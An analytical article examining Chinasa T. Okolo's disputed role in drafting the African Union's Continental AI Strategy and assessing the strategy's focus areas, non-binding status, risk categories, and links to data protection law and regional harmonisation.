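# Chinasa T. Okolo on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

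## The strategy and Okolo's part in drafting it

Chinasa T. Okolo is a Nigerian-American computer scientist who studies how African governments can regulate artificial intelligence and the data it depends on. The daughter of Nigerian immigrants, she grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, and wrote her doctoral thesis at Cornell University on how health workers in rural India understand AI, according to her website. In August 2023 she became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She has since left Brookings, founded the research organisation Technecultura and become an AI policy adviser at the United Nations, according to Lawfare's *Chinasa T. Okolo*.

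Journalists often credit Okolo with helping to write the Continental AI Strategy, the AI policy document that the African Union (AU) endorsed in July 2024. Two AU bodies were drafting documents at nearly the same time, so how far the record supports that credit depends on which document she worked on.

### The African Union bodies

All 55 African states belong to the African Union. Their heads of state meet as the Assembly, which makes the Union's most important decisions. The Executive Council, which ranks below the Assembly and consists of government ministers, usually foreign ministers, endorsed the strategy. The AU Commission, the Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, prepares texts for the ministers and heads of state to decide on.

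The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) is a separate body based in Midrand, near Johannesburg. It runs development programmes in areas such as infrastructure, trade and technology. It works on new technologies with the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). The Commission's chairperson appointed the panel's first ten members in December 2016. AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Africa* (2024) lists a chair and nine members, most of them scientists at universities or research institutes. The panel advises the Union and its member states on which technologies to adopt and how to regulate them.

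### What the strategy contains

In the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission groups its proposals under five focus areas:

- harnessing AI's benefits, in fields such as agriculture, health and education
- addressing its risks
- building the member states' capabilities, from electricity and computing power to data and skills
- cooperating within Africa and with the rest of the world
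- stimulating public and private investment

A later chapter of the same document has six focus areas, because the drafters there count governance and regulation separately.

The focus areas break down into fifteen action areas. Most concern adoption and capacity, including AI in public services and private firms, start-ups, datasets, skills and research. Those most relevant to Okolo's writing cover governance, regional cooperation and Africa's part in global rule-making.

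The drafters want AI governed at both national and regional level. A state would first enforce its existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property, and consider whether amendments could extend them to harms from AI. It would then look for gaps in areas such as labour protection for gig workers, standards for the public procurement of AI, and the approval of AI as a medical device. The drafters also propose a national AI strategy, tools for assessing the effects of AI systems, and continuing African-led research. At the continental level, they propose an advisory board, model legislation that states can adapt, and an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems". All of these proposals, including the ethics board, are non-binding guidance. Two further action areas add ethical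 principles and technical standards for safety and security.

The drafters describe regional cooperation largely as sharing knowledge and resources. Governments would compare their experience of writing AI strategies, and researchers would gain access to computing power and datasets that most single countries lack. The drafters also call for easier movement of people with AI skills and for a regional instrument on moving data across borders, in line with the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection.

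In the action area on global governance, the drafters complain that Africa has little presence in international talks on AI, which take place mostly in forums hosted by developed countries. They blame the cost of travel, poor information about events, a shortage of people with technical and policy knowledge, and the brain drain. They propose that the Commission coordinate Africa's participation, hold workshops to agree common positions before major meetings, train diplomats and use the Union's seat in the G20, the group of large economies. A related action area covers partnerships with other regions, mainly as a source of money and technical help.

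The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. Governance structures, national strategies and fundraising are planned for 2025 and 2026, followed by a review in 2027 and the core projects from 2028.

### Two drafting tracks

AUDA-NEPAD and APET began drafting before the Commission did. After meetings in Dakar and Kigali, they called African AI experts to Addis Ababa for 7–11 August 2023. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* (2023), the purpose was to finish drafting the "AU-AI Continental Strategy". That name has since caused much confusion. In August 2023 the organisers presented their own text as the continental strategy, but the first draft of the AUDA-NEPAD Roadmap, dated February 2024, has the more modest subtitle "contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". The workshop text and the Roadmap are almost certainly one document at two stages, because the same two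 bodies produced both and all three drafting experts whom AUDA-NEPAD quoted from the workshop appear in the Roadmap's credits. A disclaimer in the Roadmap states that its conclusions belong to its authors and do not necessarily represent the view of AUDA-NEPAD or the member states.

The Commission's track followed the Union's formal procedures. In 2019 the Union's committee on communication and information technology called for a working group on AI. The same committee approved a conceptual framework for a strategy in November 2023, and early in 2024 the Executive Council told the Commission to speed up the work. Online consultations followed in April. In the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, the Commission acknowledged technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. African ministers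 responsible for communications approved the strategy in June, according to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, and the Executive Council endorsed it in Accra on 18–19 July. The outline changed little between May and July, though the July version added a fifteenth action area, on information integrity and media literacy.

Experts from AUDA-NEPAD sat on the task force that guided the Commission, and the Commission thanks three of the agency's people by name. Material from the Roadmap could therefore have reached the final text, but it is unclear whether any did. The Continental AI Strategy cites a 2021 report by APET and AUDA-NEPAD in its review of earlier African work on AI, but does not mention the Roadmap there.

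A comparison of the two documents does not settle the question. The Roadmap has six pillars: human capital, infrastructure and data, an enabling environment, a favourable economic climate, partnerships, and the monitoring of national strategies. The pillars on human capital and on infrastructure correspond to the strategy's focus on capabilities, the economic pillar to investment, and partnerships to cooperation. Monitoring is a pillar in the Roadmap, whereas the Commission treats it as part of implementation. The specific proposals diverge more:

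| Subject | AUDA-NEPAD Roadmap (February 2024) | Continental AI Strategy (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | A pan-African AI law that all countries can adopt | Model legislation that states adapt to their own needs |
| Oversight | Self-regulation sector by sector, with incentives for firms to report their own breaches | Independent national institutions to enforce standards and offer redress |
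| Funding | A grant fund of US$100 million and an investment fund of US$200 million, each over five years | A regional fund for responsible AI, with no sum attached |
| Research | A new African AI Research Institute | Centres of excellence that the Union would designate |

The likeness in broad themes is poor evidence that one text drew on the other, and poorer evidence of any one person's influence. Skills, infrastructure and partnerships are staples of AI strategies everywhere. By the Commission's summary, the 2021 report already stressed skills, infrastructure, research, regulation and partnerships, and Okolo dates her own African Union work only from June 2022. (The 2021 date is not quite secure, since AUDA-NEPAD gives February 2023 for the release of an APET report with nearly the same title.)

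### The evidence on Okolo's role

In a CV from the late summer of 2023, Okolo (2023) described herself as a "Drafting Member" for the African Union's continental strategy, starting in June 2022. When she wrote that CV, the ministers' committee had not yet approved the strategy's conceptual framework, and the Executive Council had not yet told the Commission to hurry. The continental draft then nearing completion was the one AUDA-NEPAD and APET were preparing. Her 2025 CV gives the same title and start date, lists the role as ongoing, and describes the task as "developing a report to guide AI strategy & policy". That description fits an agency report at least as well as it fits a text the Executive Council had endorsed a year earlier, though the entry may simply be out of date.

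Other biographies use a looser title. The Social Science Research Council, an American research funder, calls her a former "consulting expert" on the strategy, and an older version of Okolo's website used the same phrase for her work with the African Union. Her current site combines the two titles as "consulting and drafting Member". These descriptions are consistent, but subjects usually supply such biographies themselves, so they add little independent evidence to the CVs.

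AUDA-NEPAD's own publications are better evidence because it ran the process. Its report on the August 2023 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023), includes two remarks by Okolo among those of the experts drafting the text. She argued that young Africans with a good education in AI could contribute more to global discussions, and that the strategy could encourage them to enter governance. She also predicted that the strategy would give young people access to high-quality education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The Roadmap recommends investing in STEM education that includes AI. The report does not connect Okolo with the writing of that recommendation, and her prediction is not evidence that she wrote it, because a participant may praise any part of a shared draft.

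AUDA-NEPAD credits APET and its secretariat as the Roadmap's authors. It lists Okolo, then affiliated with Cornell, among 27 people under a separate heading, "Researchers". A year later the agency issued a new version for 2025–2030, which lists her again, now with Brookings. The new Roadmap relates differently to the Continental AI Strategy. The agency calls it a "complementary resource" that turns the endorsed policy into practical steps. Her listing in the new version is weak evidence that she did new work, because the list contains the same 27 people as before, several with updated affiliations, and the agency may have carried it over.

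The endorsed strategy's acknowledgements name more than forty people, from Commission officials to staff of regional blocs and UN agencies, but not Okolo or anyone else credited in the Roadmap. This is some evidence that she did not help draft the strategy, since the Commission was willing to credit outside experts and named three contributors, Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, without listing an institution for them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Commission also thanks unnamed "African experts from AU Member States", regional communities and specialised institutions, and it may not have known about a drafter whose text came through AUDA-NEPAD.

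The documents establish that Okolo worked on a draft that AUDA-NEPAD intended as input to the Continental AI Strategy. No known public record shows which passages she wrote or what the version endorsed by the Executive Council took from that draft.

Some accounts go further. Chow (2024), in *Chinasa T. Okolo*, a profile for TIME's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, wrote that she had "contributed passages" to the African Union's strategy, and linked the words to the Union's announcement of the Commission's text. He may be right, but he does not identify the passages. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay repeated the wording in its report on the award, as did Umukoro in *How Infrastructure, Education can Boost Africa’s Adoption of AI, Development*, an interview that does not otherwise discuss her African Union drafting. Because they share the same phrase, the three publications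 amount to one source.

*Dr. Chinasa T. Okolo* (2025), a profile on the African technology site iAfrica, makes the strongest claim about her role, saying she was "instrumental in developing" the strategy and "co-authored" it. The documents support neither description. The Commission does not name her in connection with the endorsed text, and AUDA-NEPAD lists her as a researcher on its own text. There is no sign that the strategy would have turned out differently without her, as "instrumental" implies. The profile also gets easily checked facts wrong. It says 54 member states adopted the strategy, but the Union has 55 and the Executive Council made the decision. It also says Okolo grew up in Nigeria before Kansas City, where by her own account she was born.

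BusinessDay reported in 2024 that Okolo counted developing the "AU-AI Continental Strategy for Africa" among the things she was proudest of, but it did not say where she had said so. The most likely source is an interview with the technology site TechCrunch, which Okolo includes in her list of press coverage under May 2024, though this is unconfirmed. If so, she was speaking about two months before the Executive Council endorsed the Commission's text. The name in BusinessDay's report also suggests that she was referring to the other track, since AUDA-NEPAD used that name for its own draft in the summer of 2023.

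## What the strategy can and cannot do

The Executive Council's endorsement gave the Continental AI Strategy political standing but no legal force. Five days after the Council's meeting ended, Okolo said in *Shifting the narrative on AI in Africa* (2024), a Brookings podcast episode hosted by Landry Signé, that AI strategies "cannot take the place of effective AI regulation". She was talking about national strategies, as Signé had just asked her about those of Mauritius and Egypt and about South Africa's initiatives. She did not mention the continental strategy in the interview.

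### Strategy, policy and regulation

A strategy sets out what a government hopes to achieve with AI and how it intends to do so. A regulation creates duties, usually with a regulator to enforce them and a penalty for breaking them. Okolo placed a policy between the two. She praised Rwanda as the first African country, to her knowledge, to draft a national AI policy instead of a strategy. The distinction between a policy and a strategy is unclear in practice. The legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, treat the two words as names for the same kind of document, a long-term plan that legislation may later carry out.

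Okolo also said that no African country had yet enacted a formal AI policy. She was right if she meant binding law, but if cabinet approval is enough, her remark was probably out of date when the episode appeared. Ethiopia's Council of Ministers endorsed an AI policy, which Yilma and Wodajo date to June 2024.

Okolo did not think slow rule-making was necessarily bad. She said many governments lack officials who understand AI, and that schools and health care should come before AI systems that work poorly. Hasty rules for a technology that can harm people are also risky, and the European Union had passed its AI Act only that year. In the meantime, she wanted governments to close gaps in existing laws on health, labour, education and especially data privacy. The Continental AI Strategy also recommends that states start there.

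Okolo wanted an eventual AI regulation to limit the use of AI in warfare, policing and the law, but also to provide money for start-ups, better computing education and local data centres. A strategy can promote that spending, but it cannot stop a police force from using a faulty system. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* makes a harsher version of this complaint about both the continental strategy and national ones. It argues that governments have organised their frameworks around development and have failed to protect the people those frameworks are meant to serve.

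### Four groups of risk

Okolo assessed the continental strategy directly in a chapter with Mubarak Raji, a Nigerian lawyer and doctoral student at the University of Illinois. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, call it "non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument". ("Global Majority" is their term for marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania.) Much of their assessment concerns the way the African Union's drafters sorted the dangers of AI into four groups:

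- **Environmental risks:** data centres may take fresh water for cooling in regions that are already short of it.
- **System-level risks:** a system trained on biased data may discriminate against the people it assesses.
- **Structural risks:** automation may destroy jobs and widen income inequality.
- **Risks to African values:** AI developers may appropriate indigenous knowledge or misrepresent it.

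These groups describe kinds of harm, whereas the EU AI Act sorts systems into tiers by severity of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). The tier determines the legal consequences, and systems in the top tier are prohibited. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) explain in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* that a system that scores applicants for credit counts as high-risk, so its provider must demonstrate accuracy, robustness and human oversight before putting it on the market. Under the African scheme, the same system could pose a system-level risk because of bias and a structural risk because it widens the gap between men and women, but neither classification comes with steps for the lender or the regulator to take.

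Okolo and Raji contrast the strategy's "African-centric approach" with the EU's risk-based one. The contrast holds for the two lists but not for the recommended regulation, since the drafters call for "risk-based regulations" at national and regional level and name the EU AI Act among the practices that African governments should consider. A state could accept all four groups of risks and still write a law with the EU's tiers.

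Okolo and Raji also compare the strategy with the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued in February 2024. The guide sorts AI systems into three risk levels by how much human control they need. A minimal-risk system may run with very little oversight, a medium-risk one needs human intervention that varies by sector, and a high-risk one needs human control at all times. The guide has no tier for unacceptable systems. (Okolo and Raji write that it "does address" unacceptable risks, "unlike the EU AI Act", but they have almost certainly dropped a "not".) They credit the guide with providing case studies and risk-assessment templates that organisations can adapt, which the African strategy lacks.

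The comparison with the ASEAN guide is more informative than the European one. The ASEAN guide is also voluntary, so lack of legal force does not explain why the African strategy offers so little practical help. Part of the explanation is that ASEAN wrote for companies as well as governments, while the African Union Commission wrote mainly for governments and left "practical tools and standards" for later.

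The continental strategy's drafters proposed public procurement standards without specifying what a buyer should test. Uduimoh and colleagues show the kind of error a buyer could miss as a result. They tested six commercial language models on messages they had written in the style of Nigerian bank alerts and scams. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 81.8% of the legitimate messages as suspicious or fraudulent when it had no special instructions. The whole evaluation cost under $2.50 in model fees, so they conclude that the obstacle is the lack of a specification rather than the price of testing.

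### From guidance to binding law

Okolo and Raji do not explain how non-binding guidance would become a binding instrument, and they cite no provision of the strategy to support the idea. The rest of their chapter implies that the Union would first provide shared guidance, governments would then build expertise and write national rules, and a binding regional instrument would come last, when states have the capacity to apply it. To build expertise, they suggest training for officials, policy research centres at local universities and regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi.

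Okolo's other co-authored work suggests that a state need not finish building capacity before it legislates. In *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa*, Asiegbu and Okolo (2024) argued that governments must deal with weak education, health care and infrastructure "in tandem with" AI regulation. In November 2026, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni called for simultaneous attention to institutional capacity, regional coordination and accountability in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*.

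Asiegbu and Okolo also forecast that countries without an AI policy would use the Union's framework to write one, while those with existing policies "may be required to align them" with its guidelines. They described that framework as the development agency's draft and expected African leaders to endorse a continental strategy by February 2025. The Executive Council endorsed the Commission's text seven months before that date, and the text contains no such requirement. Its drafters give member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out at home, and the Council only "requested" their support. Okolo later described the strategy as non-binding, which amounts to a correction of the forecast, though the forecast was hedged.

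The first half of the forecast has held up better, at least on the surface. In July 2024 the Union's drafters counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies. A year later Okolo and Raji counted 13, though they included draft policies. Zimbabwe launched a strategy in March 2026, according to Just Security, a month after Ghana's cabinet approved one. Gabon was completing its own in November, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026).

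It is hard to say how much of this national planning the continental strategy caused. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, presents such plans as countries acting on the Union's guidance, but Rwanda published its policy in 2023, more than a year before the Union endorsed the continental strategy. Similar content is also weak evidence of influence, because Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, found that several older national strategies already shared its emphasis on good data, ethical principles and global best practice.

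Countries have had less success turning national plans into working rules. Of the twenty countries that Onunwa and Shehu (2025) assessed in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or a way to monitor progress. Nigeria's strategy of September 2025 provides for a national AI ethics commission and a steering committee, but Uduimoh and colleagues reported that neither existed a year later.

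African governments are moving slowly toward AI legislation. Yilma and Grace Mutung'u wrote in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled AI bills and that Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering laws. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner. Yilma and Mutung'u doubt that new statutes will help much where governments have not funded the bodies meant to enforce existing technology laws. Some of this legislative work predates the continental strategy. Okolo and Raji discuss a 2023 Nigerian bill that would require risk assessments and impose penalties, but they find it short on technical requirements and note that it does not distinguish between levels of risk.

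In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank issued binding rules requiring banks and payment firms to deploy automated systems against money laundering, with annual audits afterwards. As Uduimoh and colleagues point out, the rules did not specify how firms should evaluate the AI before buying it. A sector regulator can thus create legal duties without waiting for a national AI law or a continental instrument, but it can also omit a safeguard that shared guidance might have supplied.

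The evidence is weakest for the last step, a binding regional instrument. Yilma and Wodajo find no clear pathway in the strategy to a continental treaty, or even to further non-binding rules. They argue that its main purpose was diplomatic. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the Commission, told the Executive Council in July 2024 that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments" in United Nations negotiations on digital cooperation, which ended that September. The speech is good evidence of why the Commission hurried, but the strategy also has a timetable running to 2030, which a negotiating brief does not need. The companion text also encourages states to develop AI policies and regulations that reflect the strategy, so the Commission evidently wanted the strategy to have some effect within member states.

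Europe offers a precedent for Okolo and Raji's sequence. The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, and the AI Act followed in June 2024. But an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas an African Union treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The Malabo Convention needed ratification by 15 of the 55 member states to enter into force, which took nine years. The Union's record also doesn't suggest that a new treaty is close. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) examined 99 of its documents and found mostly broad digital policies and communiqués with non-binding mandates. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that the East African Community, a regional bloc, has put a draft AI document before its ministers, but it is also a strategy rather than a treaty.

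### Whose approach is it?

Okolo and Raji regard the strategy as Africa-centred. They point to its use of Ubuntu, a philosophy that stresses community, its concern for indigenous knowledge and its stated aim of solving African problems with African solutions. They also make their own connection between the environmental risks it lists and Africa's experience of mining pollution in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. The strategy's passage on those risks covers carbon emissions, water and electronic waste, which also worry governments elsewhere.

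Yilma and Wodajo take nearly the opposite view. They write that much of the strategy "seems to follow" concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. In March 2024, some of its drafters attended a meeting with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The meeting's organisers hoped to inform the African text. Most of the drafting then took place between April and July, which left little time for 55 states to work out a common position. Yilma and Wodajo also object to the passage that recommends foreign regulatory models, which names the EU AI Act alongside a Canadian bill that never became law and a British AI regulation that does not exist. They argue that without a clear African model, governments will look abroad for one.

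Uduimoh and colleagues cite Yilma and Wodajo's editorial as demonstrating that the strategy adopts foreign frameworks without fitting them to African conditions. Yilma and Wodajo are more cautious. Their editorial introduces a set of articles and does not compare the strategy with its supposed sources line by line. They also report a more favourable view from one contributor, Nanjala Nyabola, who criticises superficial appeals to Ubuntu but thinks the strategy's ethical demands point in the right direction.

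The two assessments partly concern different things. Okolo and Raji look mostly at the values and dangers the drafters named, and the African emphasis there is real. Yilma and Wodajo look at the means of regulation, on which the drafters offer few ideas of their own. The national bills support Yilma and Wodajo's prediction. Kenya's and Ethiopia's both follow the EU's risk-based approach, and Ethiopia's includes prohibitions and criminal penalties. The strategy's four groups are not a substitute for legal rules of that kind, so a government that needs a statute has reason to borrow one.

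### The record by late 2026

The first phase of the strategy's 2025–2030 timetable ends in December 2026. Besides the governance structures, national strategies and fundraising planned for that phase, the Union was supposed to set up the advisory board and designate centres of excellence. The strategy also calls on the Commission to prepare a five-year implementation plan, hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, and create an index of each country's readiness for AI.

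National strategies are the most visible result, but coverage is still patchy. According to Williams, South Africa, one of the continent's largest economies, remains at the framework stage. There is less evidence of work by the Union itself. In a statement published in April 2025, the Union said it was already supporting member states through its five-year plan (Future Media News, 2025). AUDA-NEPAD had issued its revised Roadmap that February. In May 2026, the African Union entry in the OECD's database of AI policies still listed the readiness index as planned, but the entry mostly summarises the 2024 text and may omit later work. It is unclear whether the Commission has set up the ethics board or produced the model legislation. If the index is not ready for the 2027 review, the reviewers will have to judge progress from governments' own reports and outside surveys such as Onunwa and Shehu's.

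## Coordination and harmonised regulation

The Continental AI Strategy leaves most of the work to national governments. All 55 could follow it and still have incompatible rules, because each would interpret the recommendations for itself. Okolo wants African states to act jointly, which can mean either coordination or harmonised regulation. In coordination, governments share computing infrastructure, agree on how researchers may exchange data, and pool scarce expertise. Harmonised regulation means national rules similar enough for firms and regulators to work across borders, though not necessarily a single law.

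Countries can coordinate on AI without harmonising their regulation. In *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*, Agaba reports that the members of the East African Community (EAC), a bloc of eight states, have agreed to create a fund for AI research and invest in shared infrastructure. They could do both without passing similar AI laws. Governments can also have similar laws without their regulators ever working together, for example if each copies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data privacy law.

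### The case for acting together

Okolo and Raji treat harmonised rules as one product of coordination, alongside shared infrastructure and frameworks for sharing data. They argue that African countries face common problems, that joint action would create a better environment for developing and adopting AI, and that it would strengthen Africa's voice in international negotiations. They state these benefits briefly and without examples. They say more about Latin America, where they argue that small countries gain most from pooling resources, governments avoid duplicating each other's work, and firms get more predictable rules. The same reasoning plausibly applies to Africa.

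Only the argument about innovation clearly requires similar rules. A Kenyan company selling medical software in Rwanda and Uganda would save money if all three regulators accepted the same tests and paperwork. Many common problems don't require legal change. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, Okolo (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only about 5 percent of African AI researchers have access to the computing power they need. Governments could build a shared computing centre to help the rest without amending their AI laws. They could also agree on a negotiating position while their domestic laws differ.

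### Data protection law as a starting point

Okolo made her most specific proposal for AI regulation four months before the Executive Council endorsed the strategy. In *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa*, an essay that Brookings (2024) published that March, she argued that African countries should approach AI regulation through data governance. She was addressing national governments and did not discuss the continental strategy. Her argument has five parts:

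1. AI development depends on data, so data needs regulation too.
2. About 36 of 54 African countries already had data protection laws, whereas only seven had drafted AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation.
3. The EU had taken a similar route, with the GDPR laying a foundation for the AI Act.
4. Large language models and the growing use of data workers, who label and check the material that AI systems learn from, had exposed gaps in existing laws. Governments should extend those laws to data quality, responsible sharing, transparency and data workers' labour protections.
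5. Nearly every African country had a digital ministry that could improve its data rules and eventually implement AI legislation.

Okolo accepted that security, infrastructure, climate planning and corruption rank above AI regulation. She still wanted governments to strengthen data regulation and train people before moving to AI law.

The number of African countries with data protection laws has since risen. In *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa*, Okolo (2024) put it at 38 of the African Union's 55 members, after Malawi and Ethiopia passed laws in June and July of that year. Namibia, South Sudan and The Gambia had draft laws. Okolo and Raji also give 38, but they rely partly on sources from 2022 and 2024, so the figure may now be too low. Most of these laws are recent. Only 12 countries had some form of data protection rules in 2012, according to CSEA's *Towards A Sustainable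 Regional Data Governance Model In Africa*.

The European precedent is less persuasive. The GDPR came before the AI Act, but the order alone does not show how much the earlier law helped. Asiegbu and Okolo claim only that the GDPR could "arguably" be seen as having aided the AI Act. The AI Act also has requirements that privacy law does not, such as that the provider of a high-risk system demonstrate its accuracy before selling it. An African data protection authority would need new staff and skills to check that evidence.

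Labour protection is also an awkward fit. Okolo describes data workers in Kenya who sued Facebook over poor working conditions and unfair dismissal. A privacy regulator would normally have no power over either complaint. Okolo partly addresses this by also calling for labour law reform.

### Whether data protection is enough

Okolo and Raji write that Africa's data protection laws are "insufficient to regulate AI" because they cover only the privacy of personal data. This mostly completes the argument of Okolo's 2024 essay, in which she proposed data law as a route to AI legislation, not a replacement for it. On the Brookings podcast that July she again treated data law as a stopgap, and in November she called data governance a "pathway and complement" to AI regulation.

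Her view of what governments should do first has changed more. In the essay she said they "must first" reinforce data regulation, whereas in the chapter she and Raji want data privacy to receive "equal attention". The later wording is easier to defend, because a government that waited for a complete data law would leave many harms from AI unregulated. The change may partly reflect Raji's views, since they wrote the chapter together.

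Data protection law leaves out many of the risks that the Continental AI Strategy lists. Nigeria's data protection act of 2023 lets people object to automated decisions, so it offers some protection against a biased credit-scoring system. It offers little protection against a data centre that depletes a town's water supply or a system that puts clerks out of work. It may not apply at all to a faulty crop-disease detector trained only on photographs of leaves.

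### Enforcement and the Malabo Convention

In the podcast, Okolo described the existing national laws as "quite robust" and saw weak enforcement as the main problem. She praised Kenya's regulator for pursuing offenders but said enforcement across the continent fell far short of the scale of abuse. By November she was less confident in the laws themselves, writing of a "wide disparity" in their quality and coverage.

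Her November paper describes several enforcement cases. South Africa's regulator fined the country's justice department 5 million rand (about $273,000) over failures connected with a 2021 ransomware attack. Kenya's regulator penalised four companies in 2023 for offences including harassment by lending apps and posting images of minors. Angola's regulator fined a telecoms operator for collecting personal data without authorisation. These cases show that some African authorities will act, even against a government department. But Okolo reports that offenders often ignore enforcement notices and that there is little information on whether they pay their fines. If a regulator cannot collect fines under its present law, giving it new duties on AI training data will achieve little.

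The Malabo Convention was supposed to provide common rules on data protection, cybercrime and electronic commerce. It entered into force in June 2023 with the minimum 15 ratifications. Okolo still gave that number in a July 2024 interview, and it is unclear how many states have joined since. In May 2024, Asiegbu and Okolo had called the convention the "benchmark for AI policy in Africa", which was too favourable a description of a treaty that bound so few states.

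Okolo found it hard to say whether the low number was good or bad, since most African countries already had data protection laws. This is a fair point about privacy within each country, but a regional treaty can also commit governments to common standards and to helping each other with investigations, which national laws cannot do by themselves.

CIPIT's *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region* presents the convention as a foundation for harmonised data protection in the region. Okolo, however, thinks the convention's protections are insufficient and wants the Union to write a separate convention on data protection. A narrower treaty might be easier to ratify, because a government could accept the privacy rules without the cybercrime provisions.

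The new convention is part of Okolo's RICE framework, which stands for reformation, integration, cooperation and enforcement. Governments would reform their data laws and related rules in fields such as health and education. They would then work with civil society and universities to put the changes into practice. The Union would create a body to harmonise national rules, a network of data protection authorities, and a continental supervisor to help with enforcement and settle disputes.

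Okolo would have regional blocs such as the EAC lead until a continental data protection law exists. A bloc could draft rules for members that lack the staff to write their own. (She puts the number of states without a data law at 19, but her count of 38 out of 55 leaves 17. The higher figure probably survives from the earlier count of 36.)

The blocs' record gives limited support to this plan. The Economic Community of West African States adopted an act on personal data in 2010 that set requirements for national laws and regulators. By Okolo's count, nine of its 15 members had data protection laws in 2024. The Southern African Development Community issued a model law in 2013, and the EAC drafted a legal framework for digital regulation in 2008. She found no regional measures in three other blocs, which cover the Maghreb, the Sahel and Sahara, and Central Africa. She also acknowledges that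 members of a bloc may fail to agree and that some countries belong to more than one bloc, such as Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are in both the EAC and the Southern African Development Community.

### Different states, different speeds

When Signé asked Okolo on the podcast how fast African governments should legislate, she said it depended on each government's capacity, and that Nigeria's rapid approach could turn out well or badly. Harmonisation makes this position harder to maintain, because if states legislate at different speeds, the first will set the pattern and the others must either copy it or accept that their laws will differ.

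The two ideas are compatible if states agree on common standards but apply them on different dates. Asiegbu and Okolo lean towards this approach, advising governments to align with continental policy while allowing for national circumstances. But the Malabo Convention already lets states join when they are ready, and it took nine years to enter into force. Under a regional timetable, weaker states would probably need money and staff as well as extra time.

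States diverge partly because they lack capacity, but also because their circumstances differ. Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024), in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, found mismatches between national agendas and the Union's data strategy, which they attributed to each country's circumstances. Their examples are Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique. A government whose aims differ from its neighbours' will not adopt common rules just because someone offers to draft them. Shared rules would also need national enforcement. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) cites Kenya and Ethiopia as examples of weak institutions across the continent, and recommends national bodies to oversee AI.

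### The Brussels Effect

Copying European law is an easy way for a government with few specialists to produce a statute. If enough governments do it, their laws will also resemble each other. The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules to other countries through market power and imitation. Okolo and Raji write that it helped make the GDPR a model for data protection worldwide and that the AI Act is having a similar influence. Pollicy (2025) considers the EU the main influence on digital standards in Africa, ahead of the United States and China.

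Okolo and Raji cite critics who warn that European rules may not suit poorer countries' social norms, economies or capacity for enforcement. Okolo admires how well the EU enforces the GDPR and uses it as a precedent, but she also wants African research that would reduce reliance on it. African states could follow the European sequence of data law first and AI law second and still write their own rules. European enforcement would be much harder to reproduce because it depends on well-funded regulators.

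*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, calls European influence "regulatory imperialism" and argues that laws modelled on the GDPR have imposed high costs on innovation. Okolo shares the concern about imported rules but wants stronger protection for workers and consumers, so her argument supports laws that fit local conditions better but are not necessarily lighter.

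*The Brussels effect in Africa* sorts African rules on sending data abroad into three approaches: an open one promoted by the United States, a conditional one promoted by the EU, and a control-based one promoted by China. It then uses a gravity model, which estimates trade between countries from factors such as economic size and distance, to test how each approach affects trade in digital services within Africa. It finds that the Brussels Effect did not appear to promote that trade.

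Conditional rules on data transfers could hold back trade even between countries with similar laws. Egypt's data protection law of 2020, for example, prohibits transfers to countries with insufficient protection unless the person concerned consents. Two states could pass almost identical laws and still block each other's transfers until each accepted the other's protection as sufficient. African governments would therefore need to agree to recognise each other's laws as well as word them similarly. The trade study does not show whether the GDPR is a bad model overall, because a privacy law may be worth some lost trade.

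### Mapping laws and outside influence

In November 2026, Okolo returned to the link between data and AI governance in a paper with Melody Musoni of ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, and Doreen Abiero, who is policy lead at Qhala according to her brief *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers*. They mapped data protection laws, national data strategies, and AI strategies or policy frameworks across all of Africa's regions. They found uneven progress and too little attention to how AI and data governance depend on each other. If they are right, many governments have yet to make the connection Okolo urged in 2024, even though more of them now have governance documents for both data and AI.

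They also examine how outside powers shape African choices. European influence comes through the Brussels Effect and through the extraterritorial reach of the GDPR and the AI Act. Even if an African parliament decides not to copy the GDPR, an African company offering services to people in the EU may have to comply with it. The other influences they examine are competition between the United States and China and the international AI safety summits.

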